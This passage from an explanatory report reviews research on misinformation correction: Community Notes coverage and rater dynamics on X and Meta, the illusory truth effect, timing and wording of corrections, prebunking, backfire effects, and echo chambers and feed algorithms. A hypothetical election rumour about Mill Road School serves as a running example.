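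The same surveys also asked whether the post was "accurate", and the notes made no clear difference to those answers. Wojcik and colleagues suspect that many people accept that a specific fact is wrong but still feel the post expresses a larger truth. A trial that asks only for accuracy ratings could therefore miss an effect on belief in the specific claim.

Twitter then ran a randomised test during normal use. People who could see notes on posts were 25–34% less likely to like or retweet those posts than people who couldn't. Delays in data processing put some users in the wrong group, so the true effect was probably larger. In Engadget's *X’s Community Notes feature has one job*, Keith Coleman, who runs the programme, cites outside studies which found that a note made a post 60% less likely to be shared and its author more likely to delete it.

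However, a note can only reduce sharing that happens after it appears. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026) reports that notes take more than 24 hours to appear on average, while most views of a post occur within about 72 hours. It also cites an earlier study by Chuai and colleagues, which found that the launch of Community Notes did not reduce overall engagement with misinformation on Twitter. Notes could still have a large effect on individual posts. For example, if notes cut later sharing by 30%, but arrive when half the sharing is over and appear on only one false post in ten, they would reduce the total sharing of false posts by 1.5%.

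### How many false posts get a note

X displays about a tenth of all written notes, but the share varies widely by subject. Andreou and Sirivianos analysed 2.33 million notes with at least five ratings each and found that X had published 27% of those about scams, which both camps oppose, compared with 7.4% for elections, 6.7% for immigration, and 6.3% for Israel and Gaza.

Some of the unpublished notes are bad or duplicate others, so these figures alone don't show that the system is failing. Cases in which raters reject good evidence are more worrying. In *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*, DiResta describes a rumour about vote counts for the candidate Spencer Pratt. Raters reached no consensus even though county records contradicted the rumour, the Associated Press explained how its data feed worked, and a federal prosecutor investigated and found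 nothing.

Effort may be part of the reason. *The Laziness of the Crowd* (2026) found that when a claim was harder to check, raters were slightly more likely to complain that a note was missing key points, but no more likely to call it incorrect or biased. Claims that are hard to check can rarely be rebutted both briefly and completely, and raters seem to mark notes down for that.

A better test of coverage is to take false posts and count how many carry a note. In 2024 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the US election. Fortune (2024) reports that 74% displayed no accurate note.

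Before the 2026 midterms, NewsGuard found that X had failed to flag 93.1% of its sample. Only 13 posts had a note, according to The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026). The article gives no sample size, but these figures imply 188 or 189 posts. It also describes the 93.1% as a share of false claims, but IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's X 'Failed' to Flag 93% of False US Midterm Claims* (2026) makes clear that NewsGuard counted posts. One rumour can appear in many posts, so the share of claims that X left uncorrected could be quite different. The two watchdogs also chose their posts differently, so the rise from 74% to 93.1% doesn't prove that X got worse.

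Meta is the clearest case of notes replacing professionals. When it dropped its US fact-checkers in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said their programme had led to "too much censorship", which professional fact-checkers deny. Meta now says that notes label twice as many posts a day as the fact-checkers did. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) found notes on 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025. On X the figure was 20.5%. The Instagram posts without a note included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York.

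Meta and Mantzarlis can both be right, because Meta counts all labelled posts, whatever their subject, and Mantzarlis counts posts that professionals thought worth debunking. The volunteers are evidently working on other posts. Mantzarlis reviewed Meta's notes from the midterms and found that they had reached politicians but weren't always fact-checks. Meta points out that its programme is newer than X's and needs time. For now, most of the posts that AFP debunked have no visible correction on either platform, so the implied truth effect may make them seem more accurate.

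### How much depends on a few raters

A bridging algorithm needs ratings from both sides, but those ratings can come from a small number of people. Nudo and colleagues analysed about 184 million ratings on X from 2021 to 2025 and found that 20% of raters gave about 80% of them. The most active raters were also the most partisan, and they repeatedly rated notes on the same authors far more than chance would predict.

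To find out how much the most active raters matter, Nudo and colleagues reran X's published code without them. When they removed the top ten, 4,587 of 152,565 displayed notes (3%) disappeared. Removing 10,000 raters, less than 1% of the total, changed many more results. This shows that the results depend on these raters, but not that the raters are biased. A note just above the threshold could disappear even if the ten raters were fair, because it would lose some of its supporting evidence. Still, a system that gives ten volunteers this much weight is an easy target for manipulation. Nudo and colleagues suggest limiting how much one person can rate, or giving the heaviest users less weight.

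The agreement behind a note is also unstable. Chuai and colleagues followed 43,782 notes that X displayed between late 2022 and mid-2024, and found that 30.2% later disappeared. Once a note was public, ratings came in much faster. Raters who usually agreed with the note's author approved of it more, and those who usually disagreed voted it down. Notes on posts about health or politics, and on posts by influential accounts, disappeared most often. X was probably right to remove some of these notes, since more ratings can expose an early mistake. But the pattern suggests that many later raters voted according to which side a note seemed to help. A platform could reduce the problem by giving less weight to ratings that arrive after a note is displayed. X already stops rescoring most notes after 14 days.

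X's own incentives may also distort the ratings. *Auditing the Auditors* (2026) describes a score called Rating Impact, which rises when a contributor's rating matches the eventual verdict on a note and falls when it doesn't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes, which keeps out careless raters but also gives people a reason to guess how others will rate a note. The bridging algorithm depends on independent judgement, so a tool that rewards raters should rely on ratings made before any result is visible. Wojcik and colleagues did this in the pilot by counting only early ratings towards a rater's reliability.

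### Disagreement along a second axis

The algorithm places all raters on a single line, which in practice runs roughly from political left to right. Two raters who vote for the same party are in the same place on that line, even if only one of them trusts public health agencies. If both approve of a note, the algorithm doesn't count it as agreement across a divide.

Andreou and Sirivianos tested whether one axis is enough by refitting X's basic model to 212.9 million ratings. On a later, smaller release of the data, adding a second axis reduced the error in predicting unseen ratings by 6%, while a third reduced it by only 0.3%. To check that the second axis didn't just reflect the notes' subject matter, they estimated each rater's position from notes on eight topics, then predicted how the same people would rate notes on two others, Covid and Ukraine. The second axis improved those predictions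 more than the first.

They interpret the new axis as trust in institutions. That is plausible, since notes on Covid and Ukraine lie furthest from its center, but the axis from the prediction test only weakly matched the one they had named.

The split has a large effect on which notes appear. Among notes that had at least 100 ratings and hardly divided raters politically, X displayed 71.5% of those that also caused little division on the second axis, but only 11.7% of those that caused the most. Adding an axis to the model wouldn't get the missing notes displayed, because their helpfulness scores stay low either way, so a platform would have to change its rule. If it required agreement on both axes, it would show fewer notes than now. If it accepted agreement on either one, it would show more, including some that many people distrust.

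The Mill Road rumour could easily cause this kind of split. The best evidence against it is an official list, and Ruth's neighbours distrust officials whichever party they vote for. A local rumour may also attract too few raters. Andreou and Sirivianos found this problem with Greek notes, which typically had 19 ratings each, compared with 37 for all notes. X published 7.8% of the Greek notes and 10.9% overall, and the gap closed once they adjusted for the number of ratings.

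### The case for notes

Defenders of community notes can reply that professional verdicts have a weakness too, since many people reject them in advance. Wojcik and colleagues cite a 2019 survey in which about 70% of Republicans expected fact-checkers to favour one side. Nudo and colleagues cite research in which people across the political spectrum trusted community notes more than labels from professional fact-checkers. Notes could therefore change more minds even though they are less complete.

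The other main argument for using volunteers is scale, since they can cover subjects and places that no fact-checker does. Meta's claim of twice the daily volume supports this, but it doesn't show how much the additional notes matter.

X's system is also unusually open because X publishes its ratings and code, which allowed outsiders to find the heavy raters, the disappearing notes and the second axis. Outsiders can't reproduce a newsroom's editorial decisions in the same way. But this openness depends on the company. Andreou and Sirivianos found that X keeps only the newest release of its data online. The June 2026 release gave them over 212 million usable ratings, but the release three weeks later gave them fewer than 60 million.

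Nudo and colleagues report that volunteers often rely on professional fact-checks when they write notes, so a platform that stops paying for fact-checks may also weaken its notes. A safer design would keep professionals for claims where a mistake does serious harm, such as claims about where to vote, and use volunteers for the far larger number that professionals never reach.

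## Correcting a claim that people have already seen

By the time the election office denies the Mill Road rumour, Ruth has already seen it three times. Because of the illusory truth effect, each exposure has probably made the rumour seem a little truer, so the denial is less likely to convince her. Designers can still choose when a correction appears, what readers do when they first see a claim, and whether the correction repeats it.

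### Why repetition makes a claim seem truer

In 1977, Hasher and colleagues asked people to rate how valid statements were, such as "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies", which is false. Two and four weeks later, the same people rated more statements, some of them repeats. As *That's just like, your opinion, man* recounts, they rated the repeated statements as more valid than the new ones, whether the statements were true or false.

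Most later experiments have two phases, often in a single sitting. In the exposure phase, participants read a list of statements or rate how interesting they are. In the test phase, they rate the truth of a second list, which mixes the old statements with new ones. The effect is the difference between the average truth ratings of the old and new statements. Researchers usually choose obscure trivia so that few participants already know whether the statements are true.

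The standard explanation for why repeated claims seem truer is processing fluency, the ease with which the mind takes in information. A sentence is easier to process the second time, and people take that ease as a sign of truth. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* notes that printing a claim in a more readable colour contrast can also make it seem truer. A newer explanation is that repetition strengthens the links in memory between a statement's concepts, so the statement seems more coherent. Under both explanations, a paraphrase should work as well as an exact repeat, and experiments have mostly found that it does. Software that looks for repeats of a false claim therefore has to recognise paraphrases as well as exact copies.

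Trusting repetition may also be sensible. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* presents a formal model in which people form more accurate beliefs by giving repeated statements more credence, provided the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes mistakes. As a simpler example, suppose Ruth is undecided, and a neighbour who is right 80% of the time tells her the rumour. She should think it 80% likely, and a second, independent report from an equally reliable neighbour should raise that to 94%. If the neighbours were right only 30% of the time, the first report should lower her belief to 30% and the second to 16%.

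The same paper reports an experiment with 4,947 people, in which repetition had a much smaller effect on belief when most of the statements were false than when most were true. More than half of the people in the mostly false condition showed no effect. By contrast, *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* (Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues, 2025) reports that repetition raised belief in claims about products from invented brands to a similar degree in a group that saw 60% of the claims labelled "Advertising" and a group that saw only 20% labelled that way. Advertising isn't always false, so repetition may have less effect only when a source is plainly unreliable.

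The fluency and rational accounts can both be right. In the published *Peer Review File* for a recent meta-analysis, a referee points out that ease of processing is often a sign of truth, and that people go wrong when they overlook what caused the ease. Ruth came across the rumour in a post, a conversation and a screenshot, but all three probably go back to the same post, so together they are only as much evidence as a single report.

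### How large the effect is

*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 366 effect sizes from 182 studies with 31,184 participants. On average, repeating a statement raised its truth rating by g = 0.37, with a confidence interval from 0.30 to 0.44. If ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a repeated statement will be higher than one of a new statement about 60% of the time.

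That average is adjusted for small-study effects. Small studies tend to report larger effects, often because those that find nothing stay unpublished. Without the adjustment, the average was 0.57, according to the paper's *Supplementary Information*.

Even the corrected figure is best treated as approximate, because so many older papers left out statistics needed for a meta-analysis. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, gave up a planned meta-analysis for that reason. Ye and colleagues instead estimated the missing values, including standard deviations for 136 of the 366 effects. The average ranged from 0.35 to 0.44 depending on the estimation method, so the missing data don't cast doubt on whether the effect exists.

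The conditions of the experiment make a large difference:

| Condition | Effect of repetition (g) |
|---|---|
| Trivia and other plain statements | 0.41 |
| News headlines | 0.17 |
| Participants first read or heard the statements passively | 0.47 |
| Participants first did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 |
| Participants first judged whether the statements were true | 0.10 |
| No cue about truth at first sight | 0.43 |
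| A cue that the statement was false | −0.18 |

These figures come from groups of studies that also differ in other ways. Headlines are the closest match to what a correction tool will be used on, and their figure of 0.17 is less than half the one for plain statements. It means that a repeated headline gets a higher rating than a new one only about 55% of the time. Ye and colleagues suggest that people may read social media posts more warily than trivia.

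A small effect can still matter when people see a claim often, although later exposures add less. EBSCO's encyclopedia entry *Illusory truth effect* reports that belief rises most at the second encounter and little after that, even in a study with up to 27 repetitions. Higher belief also doesn't always change behaviour. In *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*, people who had seen false anti-vaccine headlines several times rated them as more accurate than people who had seen them once did (d = 0.33), but the two groups did not differ in their intentions to get vaccinated.

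### Fake headlines and the "disputed" tag

The experiments that most resemble a social media feed are in *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News* (Pennycook, Cannon and Rand, 2018). In one, 949 Americans looked at 12 headlines, half of them fake, laid out as Facebook posts, and said whether they would share each one. After about a minute of unrelated questions, they rated the accuracy of those headlines and 12 new ones on a scale from 1 to 4.

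Participants rated the accuracy of fake headlines at 1.77 on average if they had seen them before and 1.65 if they hadn't. Few people believed the fake headlines either way, but the number whose average rating was on the "accurate" side of the scale rose from 38 to 73 with prior exposure. The effect also appeared for headlines that went against a person's politics and for headlines that people didn't remember seeing. But in another experiment, repeating "The earth is a perfect square" didn't make it seem more accurate.

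For half of the participants, the fake headlines in the first phase carried Facebook's "disputed" notice. People noticed it, and the share of fake headlines they would consider sharing fell from 35% to 24%. They also rated fake headlines as slightly less accurate afterwards. But they still rated fake headlines they had seen with the notice as more accurate than fake headlines they had never seen. One exposure raised belief about as much as the notice lowered it, so a headline shown with the notice was roughly as believable as one without it that people were seeing for the first time.

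In a follow-up experiment, 566 people returned after a week. On average, they rated fake headlines 1.60 if they were new to them, 1.66 if they had seen them once, and 1.70 if they had seen them twice. The results for the notice were less consistent than before. In the main analysis, which left out headlines that participants already knew before the experiment, repetition raised belief despite the notice. When the researchers included those headlines, the notice removed most of the effect. They suggest that people may remember a warning better when they already know the story.

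The notice was also vague, because a disputed claim may still be true. Ye and colleagues cite later work in which a plain "false" label eliminated the repetition effect. Designers should therefore use the plain label wherever the evidence supports it.

### Before, during or after the claim

Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues (2021), in *Timing matters when correcting fake news*, tested when a verdict should appear. Across two experiments, 2,683 people rated 18 true and 18 false headlines. Some saw a "true" or "false" tag just before each headline, some alongside it, and some just after reading and rating it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags.

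| When the tag appeared | Change in misjudged headlines a week later, compared with no tag |
|---|---|
| Before | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other |
| During | 8.6% fewer |
| After | 25.3% fewer |

This is probably because a verdict works as feedback when it follows a judgement. Readers who have just decided that a headline is true, and then learn that it is false, are surprised and remember the verdict. If they see "false" first, they may skip the headline and never connect it with the verdict.

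These totals overstate how much a typical correction tool would gain from waiting. For false headlines alone, tags shown afterwards did only slightly better than tags shown alongside, and the difference was not statistically significant. Most of the advantage came from "true" tags on true headlines, and few platforms use such tags. Participants had also rated every headline before they saw the verdict. Brashier and colleagues acknowledge that a person who scrolls past a post may form no opinion for the verdict to contradict.

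In this experiment, "after" also meant seconds later, and everyone was certain to see the tag. On a platform, a label that appears a day later misses people who saw the post and moved on. Holding back a finished verdict in the hope of a better effect would therefore be a mistake. A platform can label the post at once for new viewers and send the verdict separately to people who have already seen it.

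Other experiments give some support to such follow-up messages. In seven comparisons in the meta-analysis, participants learned which statements were false only after the exposure phase. They then rated the repeated false statements as much less true than new ones (g = −0.90). When statements were labelled "false" instead, repetition still raised belief somewhat (g = 0.27), although that estimate rests on five comparisons and its confidence interval includes zero. Feedback in these experiments sometimes came just before the final ratings, when it was easy to remember, so an alert read days earlier will probably do less.

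### Prebunking

Prebunking means preparing people for misinformation before they meet it. *Inoculating Against Fake News About COVID-19* presents it as an answer to slow fact-checking and compares it to a vaccine. People see a weakened example of a misleading argument and an explanation of how it misleads, so that they can recognise such arguments later. Brashier and colleagues cite one study in which reading about "fake experts" protected people against myths about climate science, and another in which a game about disinformation tactics helped players spot fake news.

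The poor result for tags shown before a headline is weak evidence against this method, because those participants saw only the word "true" or "false", with no explanation and no practice. *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* tested a stronger warning before each headline and followed people for two weeks. The warnings helped at first, but partisan bias returned with time, so even a strong warning may need repeating.

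A claim-specific warning also requires someone to predict the claim. Nobody could have predicted the claim about a burst pipe at Mill Road School, but false stories about closed polling stations are common enough to be predictable. A month before the vote, the election office could tell voters that such rumours often circulate before elections, explain that they usually name a real school to sound credible, and link to the official list. The link matters because general advice about spotting misinformation made Americans doubt true claims in the experiment by Hoes and colleagues.

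### What readers do when they first see a claim

An accuracy prompt asks people to consider whether something is true. It needs no verdict, so a platform can use it on a claim that nobody has checked. In their second experiment, Bell and colleagues asked participants to judge whether each product claim was true when they first saw it, instead of only reading it. Later, these participants rated repeated and new claims as equally true.

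Calvillo and Smelter (2020), in *An initial accuracy focus reduces the effect of prior exposure*, found the same pattern with news headlines in two experiments. Repetition raised later accuracy ratings among people who had first rated how interesting the headlines were, but not among those who had first rated how true they were. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant in the first experiment, so the researchers ran a larger second experiment.

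However, a prompt can remove the repetition effect without reducing belief in false claims. In that first experiment, the prompt narrowed the gap between old and new headlines, but people who had rated truth later gave the repeated false headlines an average of 2.29 out of 4, compared with 2.30 from people who had rated interest. Tests of a prompt should therefore look at the ratings of the false claims as well as the gap.

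Two other findings suggest limits to prompts. Ye and colleagues report that the benefit seems to wear off after about two days. Calvillo and Smelter describe earlier experiments in which judging whether a statement was true on first seeing it helped only when people knew enough to recognise the false ones. Ruth doesn't know whether a pipe has burst at the school, so asking her to think about accuracy may do little unless the prompt also links to the list of polling stations.

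A lighter measure is to warn people at encoding, when they first take in a claim. In *Warning and contextual mechanisms in the illusory truth effect*, Navarrete, Lorenzoni and Vespignani (2026) told participants that half of the statements they would see were false. The warning lowered belief in repeated statements without changing belief in new ones, as a designer would want. In two further experiments, they placed unfamiliar statements among either obviously true or obviously false ones. The obviously false statements lowered belief in all the unfamiliar ones, whether or not they had been repeated.

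In the meta-analysis, however, repetition effects were similar in studies with and without a warning. This comparison is rough because many papers don't record whether participants got a warning, and asking people to judge truth may itself act as a warning. The laboratory warning would also be hard to use on a platform. "Half of these statements are false" was accurate in the experiment, but it would be badly wrong in an ordinary feed and would encourage people to distrust accurate news.

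### Whether a correction may repeat the false claim

If repetition makes a claim seem truer, a correction that repeats the claim might strengthen people's belief in it. Researchers call this the familiarity backfire effect. It differs from the worldview backfire effect, in which people cling to a belief because the correction threatens their values.

The fear grew largely out of an unpublished study by Skurnik, Yoon and Schwarz, which Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick (2020) describe in *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*. Participants read a flyer that set out "myths vs. facts" about the flu vaccine. Half an hour later, they remembered many of the myths as facts and viewed the vaccine less favourably than people who hadn't seen the flyer. A related published study found that older adults were more likely to misremember a myth as a fact after several retractions than after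 one, but it had no group that never saw the myths. On this basis, guides for journalists and science communicators advised against repeating a myth.

Later experiments didn't support the advice. Cameron and colleagues tested several ways of correcting flu vaccine myths, including the same flyer, and measured people's knowledge before and a week after. The flyer did best and a version that gave only the facts did worst. Another team found that corrections worked better when they restated the false claim, probably because readers could see what was being corrected.

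A correction might still introduce a false claim to people who had never heard it. Ecker and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 1,718 people, using claims that almost nobody knew. Participants saw only the claims, only fact-checks that restated each claim with a "true" or "false" tag, both, or neither. The main measure was how closely, on a scale from 0 to 10, people's answers to related questions fitted the false claims.

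The first experiment found a small backfire effect. After a week, people who had seen only the fact-checks scored 5.40, compared with 5.06 for people who had seen nothing. But when the researchers asked directly about the claims, the two groups believed them equally. The backfire did not recur in the second, larger experiment, where the two groups scored 4.99 and 5.01 after a week. The researchers concluded that the three experiments together provided substantial evidence against a backfire effect.

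In the second experiment, people who had seen only the false claims scored 5.51 after a week, while people who had seen the claims and then the fact-checks scored 4.98. The correction had brought them back to the level of people who had never seen the claims. Seeing only the fact-check lowered people's scores to 3.65 at first, but a week later they were no better off than people who had seen nothing. Sending a correction to people who haven't seen the rumour is therefore fairly safe, but it may not have much lasting benefit.

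Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*, looked for conditions in which corrections might still backfire. They ran three experiments with 1,156 people, using invented news reports. In one report, a football club's chairman denies that a player is missing a match because of a failed drug test, although the report hasn't mentioned drugs before. Such denials didn't backfire, either immediately or after a week, but the results were mixed for stories in which readers would probably distrust the denial.

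In most corrections, then, designers can state the false claim clearly enough for readers to recognise it. They need to take more care when a distrusted source is denying something that few people have heard. If Ruth's neighbours hadn't yet heard the rumour, an unprompted message from the council that "there is no burst pipe at Mill Road" might make some of them wonder whether there was one. A message that the school is open for voting would give them the useful fact without raising that doubt.

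### Signs that a correction came too late

Most views of a post happen before its label appears. If a post's hourly views halve every 12 hours, a label added after 6 hours is in time for 71% of the views, one added after 24 hours for 25%, and one added after 48 hours for 6%. Community notes on X take more than a day to appear on average, so many of them probably miss most of the audience. A platform should record the percentage of views that come after the label for every labelled post, because simply counting labels gives one added after 48 hours the same weight as one added after 6.

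Total views of a correction can be misleading. If a fact-check gets 200,000 views but only 10,000 come from people who saw the rumour, most of its audience didn't need the correction. A better measure is the share of people exposed to the claim who later saw the correction. Platforms can calculate this from their own logs, but an outside fact-checker usually can't, and may have to survey people about whether they saw the claim and the correction.

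Screenshots and reworded posts repeat a claim without its correction label, and each one exposes readers to the claim again. If unlabeled copies keep gaining views after the original has a label, the software that matches copies to the original is missing them.

Finally, a correction can arrive on time and still be too weak to offset the earlier exposure. A trial can detect this by asking people to rate the accuracy of false claims they have already seen with a label and of false claims that are new to them. If they rate the labelled claims as equally or more accurate, as they did with Facebook's "disputed" notice, the label has at best cancelled out the effect of the exposure.

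## Getting corrections to people in like-minded networks

Even if the election office had denied the Mill Road rumour within an hour, Ruth might never have read the denial. In an echo chamber, nobody she follows would pass it on. In a filter bubble, a friend might post it, but the platform would rank it too low for her to see. Or she might scroll past it because she expects to dislike it. Researchers call this selective exposure, the habit of choosing information that fits one's views.

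A platform can use its own logs to find which cause matters most. Suppose 1,000 people saw the rumour. Of these, 200 follow an account that posted the correction, 100 of those followers saw it in their feeds, and 50 opened it. If all 1,000 followed such an account and the other rates stayed the same, 250 people would open the correction. If ranking were perfect, so that all 200 followers saw the correction, only 100 would open it. The total would also be 100 if everyone who now sees the correction opened it. In this case the designer should start with people's contacts.

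The last step needs a comparison, because people scroll past most posts. If these users open about half of all similar posts, they aren't avoiding the correction in particular.

Most outside researchers lack such logs and have had to infer the causes from retweets, surveys and browsing records, which partly explains why they disagree.

### Why researchers disagree about echo chambers

Hartmann, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Systematic Review of Echo Chamber Research*, examined 129 studies published through 2023. They counted 76 that supported the existence of echo chambers on social media, 27 with mixed results, and 26 that found little or no support.

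Whether researchers found echo chambers depended heavily on their method. In 85 of the studies, they analysed social media data, usually by mapping who retweets, follows or replies to whom and using software to look for clusters of like-minded users. Researchers who work this way tend to find echo chambers, while those who ask people about everything they read and watch, including newspapers and television, mostly don't.

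A map of reposts and a survey could describe Ruth quite differently. The map would place her deep inside a cluster, because she only passes on what her neighbours write. In the survey, she might mention the regional news on television and a sister who works for the council. The map shows whose messages she endorses, but a designer needs to know whether anything reaches her from outside, which the survey shows. Neither method shows whether a particular correction reached her.

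Results also vary with the platform and the type of interaction researchers map. On the Chinese platform Weibo, one team found that reposting drove users apart while commenting brought them closer to consensus. Several teams found more segregation on Facebook than on Reddit, where users have more control over what they are recommended.

Hartmann and colleagues conclude that the findings overall support the echo chamber hypothesis. The number of supporting studies is weak evidence, because two-thirds of all the studies reviewed used the kind of data that tends to produce this result. The review also counts filter bubbles as echo chambers, so its totals can't show whether people or algorithms are responsible. Most of the studies of a particular platform used Twitter or Facebook, where data was easiest to get. There is little research on messaging apps, where many neighbourhood groups meet.

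*Brexit Means Brexit* (Rizoiu, Khuu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 871,955 posts and comments from a Reddit forum about Brexit. The researchers gave each user a score from −1 (against Brexit) to +1 (for it), then multiplied the scores of the two people in each exchange. The product is positive for people on the same side and negative for opponents. Nearly 40% of interactions were between like-minded users, and the researchers call echo chambers "quantifiably dominant". That wording is strong for a share below half, but 58% of the user scores were exactly zero, so many of the other exchanges probably involved someone with no visible side rather than an opponent. The data also leaves out people who read the forum without posting.

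Records of what appears on people's screens avoid that last problem. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023), a collaboration with Meta, used data on all active adult Facebook users in the United States. In the summer of 2020, the median user got 50.4% of the posts in their feed from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics, and 14.7% from those with opposing politics. Most users did not have heavily one-sided feeds, but about one in five, or 48 million of the 231 million Americans using Facebook each month, got more than three-quarters of their posts from like-minded sources.

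These figures classify content by who posted it, regardless of topic, so a like-minded friend's holiday photos count as like-minded content. News made up only 6.7% of what the median user saw, and a correction published as a news story competes with other news for that small share.

### What the algorithm adds

A feed algorithm can hide corrections even if it doesn't match posts to users' politics. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) collected the first 100 posts users would see in both the algorithmic and the chronological feed on X. In 2023, posts from news organisations made up about 27% of the chronological feed but only 11% of the algorithmic one. Political activists and entertainment accounts had a larger share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one. Posts in the algorithmic feed also had nearly five times as many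 likes on average, which suggests that a sober correction would do badly there.

Official accounts appeared about equally often in both feeds, so X's algorithm at that time would probably have hidden a newspaper's correction more than the election office's own post.

The same data only partly supports the idea of a filter bubble. The algorithm showed both Democrats and other users more activists from their own side. But it also raised the conservative share of political posts in Democrats' feeds from 5.4% to 9.3%, whereas a filter bubble should lower it.

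Algorithms also build on choices that users have already made. Rizoiu and colleagues cite work showing that software that suggests new contacts strengthens echo chambers only where people already cluster. In *Neutral bots probe political bias on social media*, researchers ran automated accounts that behaved neutrally but started by following different news sources. Those that began with the right-wing site Breitbart ended up with the most links to low-credibility sites, almost 15% of the links in their feeds. Each group had only three accounts, so the exact figure means little.

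Web search gives clearer evidence that people choose to visit unreliable sites. According to *Current engagement with unreliable sites from web search driven by navigational search*, people who searched for an unreliable site by name went on to engage with one 93% of the time, compared with 0.3% for other searches. Changing the ranking of ordinary search results would do little to reduce visits from people who search for these sites by name.

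### Do people avoid fact-checks?

The best-known evidence that people in like-minded networks rarely engage with corrections comes from Facebook. *Debunking in a world of tribes* (Zollo, Bessi and colleagues, 2017) analysed the public activity of 54 million users from 2010 to 2014 on pages about science, conspiracy theories and debunking. It classed people as conspiracy or science users if at least 95% of their likes went to that kind of page. Of the 9.79 million conspiracy users, 117,736 (1.2%) ever commented on any of the 50,220 debunking posts. Science users left 67% of the likes on those posts, and conspiracy users left less than 7%.

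Zollo and colleagues conclude that conspiracy users mainly ignored the corrections, but their data can't show this because it records likes and comments, not views. Someone may read a debunking post and accept it without liking it or commenting. The conspiracy users who did comment became more active on conspiracy pages afterwards. This could be a backfire effect, but those users also commented more in general, and people may comment on debunking posts just when their interest in conspiracies is growing.

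Browsing records come closer to measuring what people read. In *Exposure to untrustworthy websites in the 2016 U.S. election*, Guess, Nyhan and Reifler tracked the web visits of 2,525 consenting Americans in the last weeks of the campaign and just after it. About 44% visited an untrustworthy site, and 25% visited at least one page on a fact-checking site.

In the paper's data, 42% of people who visited untrustworthy sites read fact-checks, compared with 12% of everyone else, presumably because some people read more political material of every kind. But of 111 people who had read an article that fact-checkers had debunked, only three also read the fact-check that debunked it. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from below 1% to about 8%, which would still be low. Few people seem to have searched for corrections, either. Google appeared among the next few pages after only 2%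 of visits to untrustworthy sites, half the rate for ordinary news sites.

Selective sharing can further limit which fact-checks people see. During the 2012 presidential campaign, partisans on Twitter mostly shared fact-checks that reflected well on their own candidate or badly on the other one. Someone who got fact-checks only from political allies would therefore have seen plenty of corrections, but few that challenged their own side.

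All of this evidence is old, and the platforms have changed a great deal since. Newer data points to a more mundane problem than avoidance. In *Inattention and Differential Exposure*, Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues tracked about 1,600 Americans around the 2020 election and about 1,500 around the 2022 midterms. They used a language model to find the articles about election fraud that these people opened and to judge whether each one questioned the claim that fraud was widespread.

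| Share who opened at least one such page | Biden voters | Trump voters |
|---|---|---|
| Any article on election fraud, 2020 | 55% | 44% |
| An article questioning the fraud claims, 2020 | 54% | 42% |
| A fact-check on election fraud, 2020 | 9% | 4% |
| A fact-check on election fraud, 2022 | 1.7% | 0.9% |

Trump voters opened fewer fact-checks than Biden voters, but even if they had opened them as often, 91% would still have opened none. Most people in both camps read little about the subject. Just 1% of participants accounted for 64% of fact-check views in 2020 and all of them in 2022.

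Selective exposure took a milder form. Among Trump voters who read anything about fraud in 2020, 70% read more articles that questioned the claims than articles that didn't, so they were not cut off from sceptical coverage. But within a week of reading a sceptical article, they read one that left the claims unchallenged about 34% of the time, twice the rate for Biden voters. The later article may have undone some of the correction's effect.

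Lavigne and colleagues also ran an experiment in which people read a short fact-check of the fraud claims. It lowered belief in false claims by 0.18 standard deviations and improved discernment among both Trump's supporters and his opponents. This suggests that the people who missed the fact-checks would have benefited from them. However, the browsing data doesn't include posts and headlines that people saw inside social media apps, or anything on television. Someone who saw a warning label on Facebook but never opened a fact-check would appear to have seen no correction.

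### Experiments that changed the feed

If one-sided feeds sustain false beliefs, mixing the feed might weaken them. Nyhan and colleagues tested this during the 2020 election with 23,377 Facebook users. For three months, Facebook ranked posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups lower for a randomly chosen half of the users. These posts made up 36.2% of what that half saw, compared with 53.7% for the control group.

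Most of the space went to sources with no clear leaning, and the share from political opponents rose only from 20.7% to 27.9%. People also reacted more often to the like-minded posts they still saw. After the election, the two groups didn't differ measurably on any of eight attitudes, including belief in false claims, and the researchers could rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more. That limit is less than half the average effect of one political fact-check, 0.29. Three months of a more mixed feed therefore seems to have done less than a single correction, though the comparison is rough because the measures differ.

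In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, another part of the Meta project, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political and untrustworthy content, but their political knowledge and attitudes didn't change significantly. The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* reports that a third experiment, which reduced reshared posts, also had no detectable effect on attitudes.

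Gauthier and colleagues, by contrast, found that X's algorithmic feed shifted some users' political views. In the summer of 2023, they paid users to spend seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, either algorithmic or chronological, and 4,965 people finished the study. Among the roughly one quarter who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved towards more conservative positions on policy and current events by about 0.12 standard deviations. For example, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on the people who had been using it, even though that group was three times as large. Neither switch changed people's party loyalty or their hostility towards the other party.

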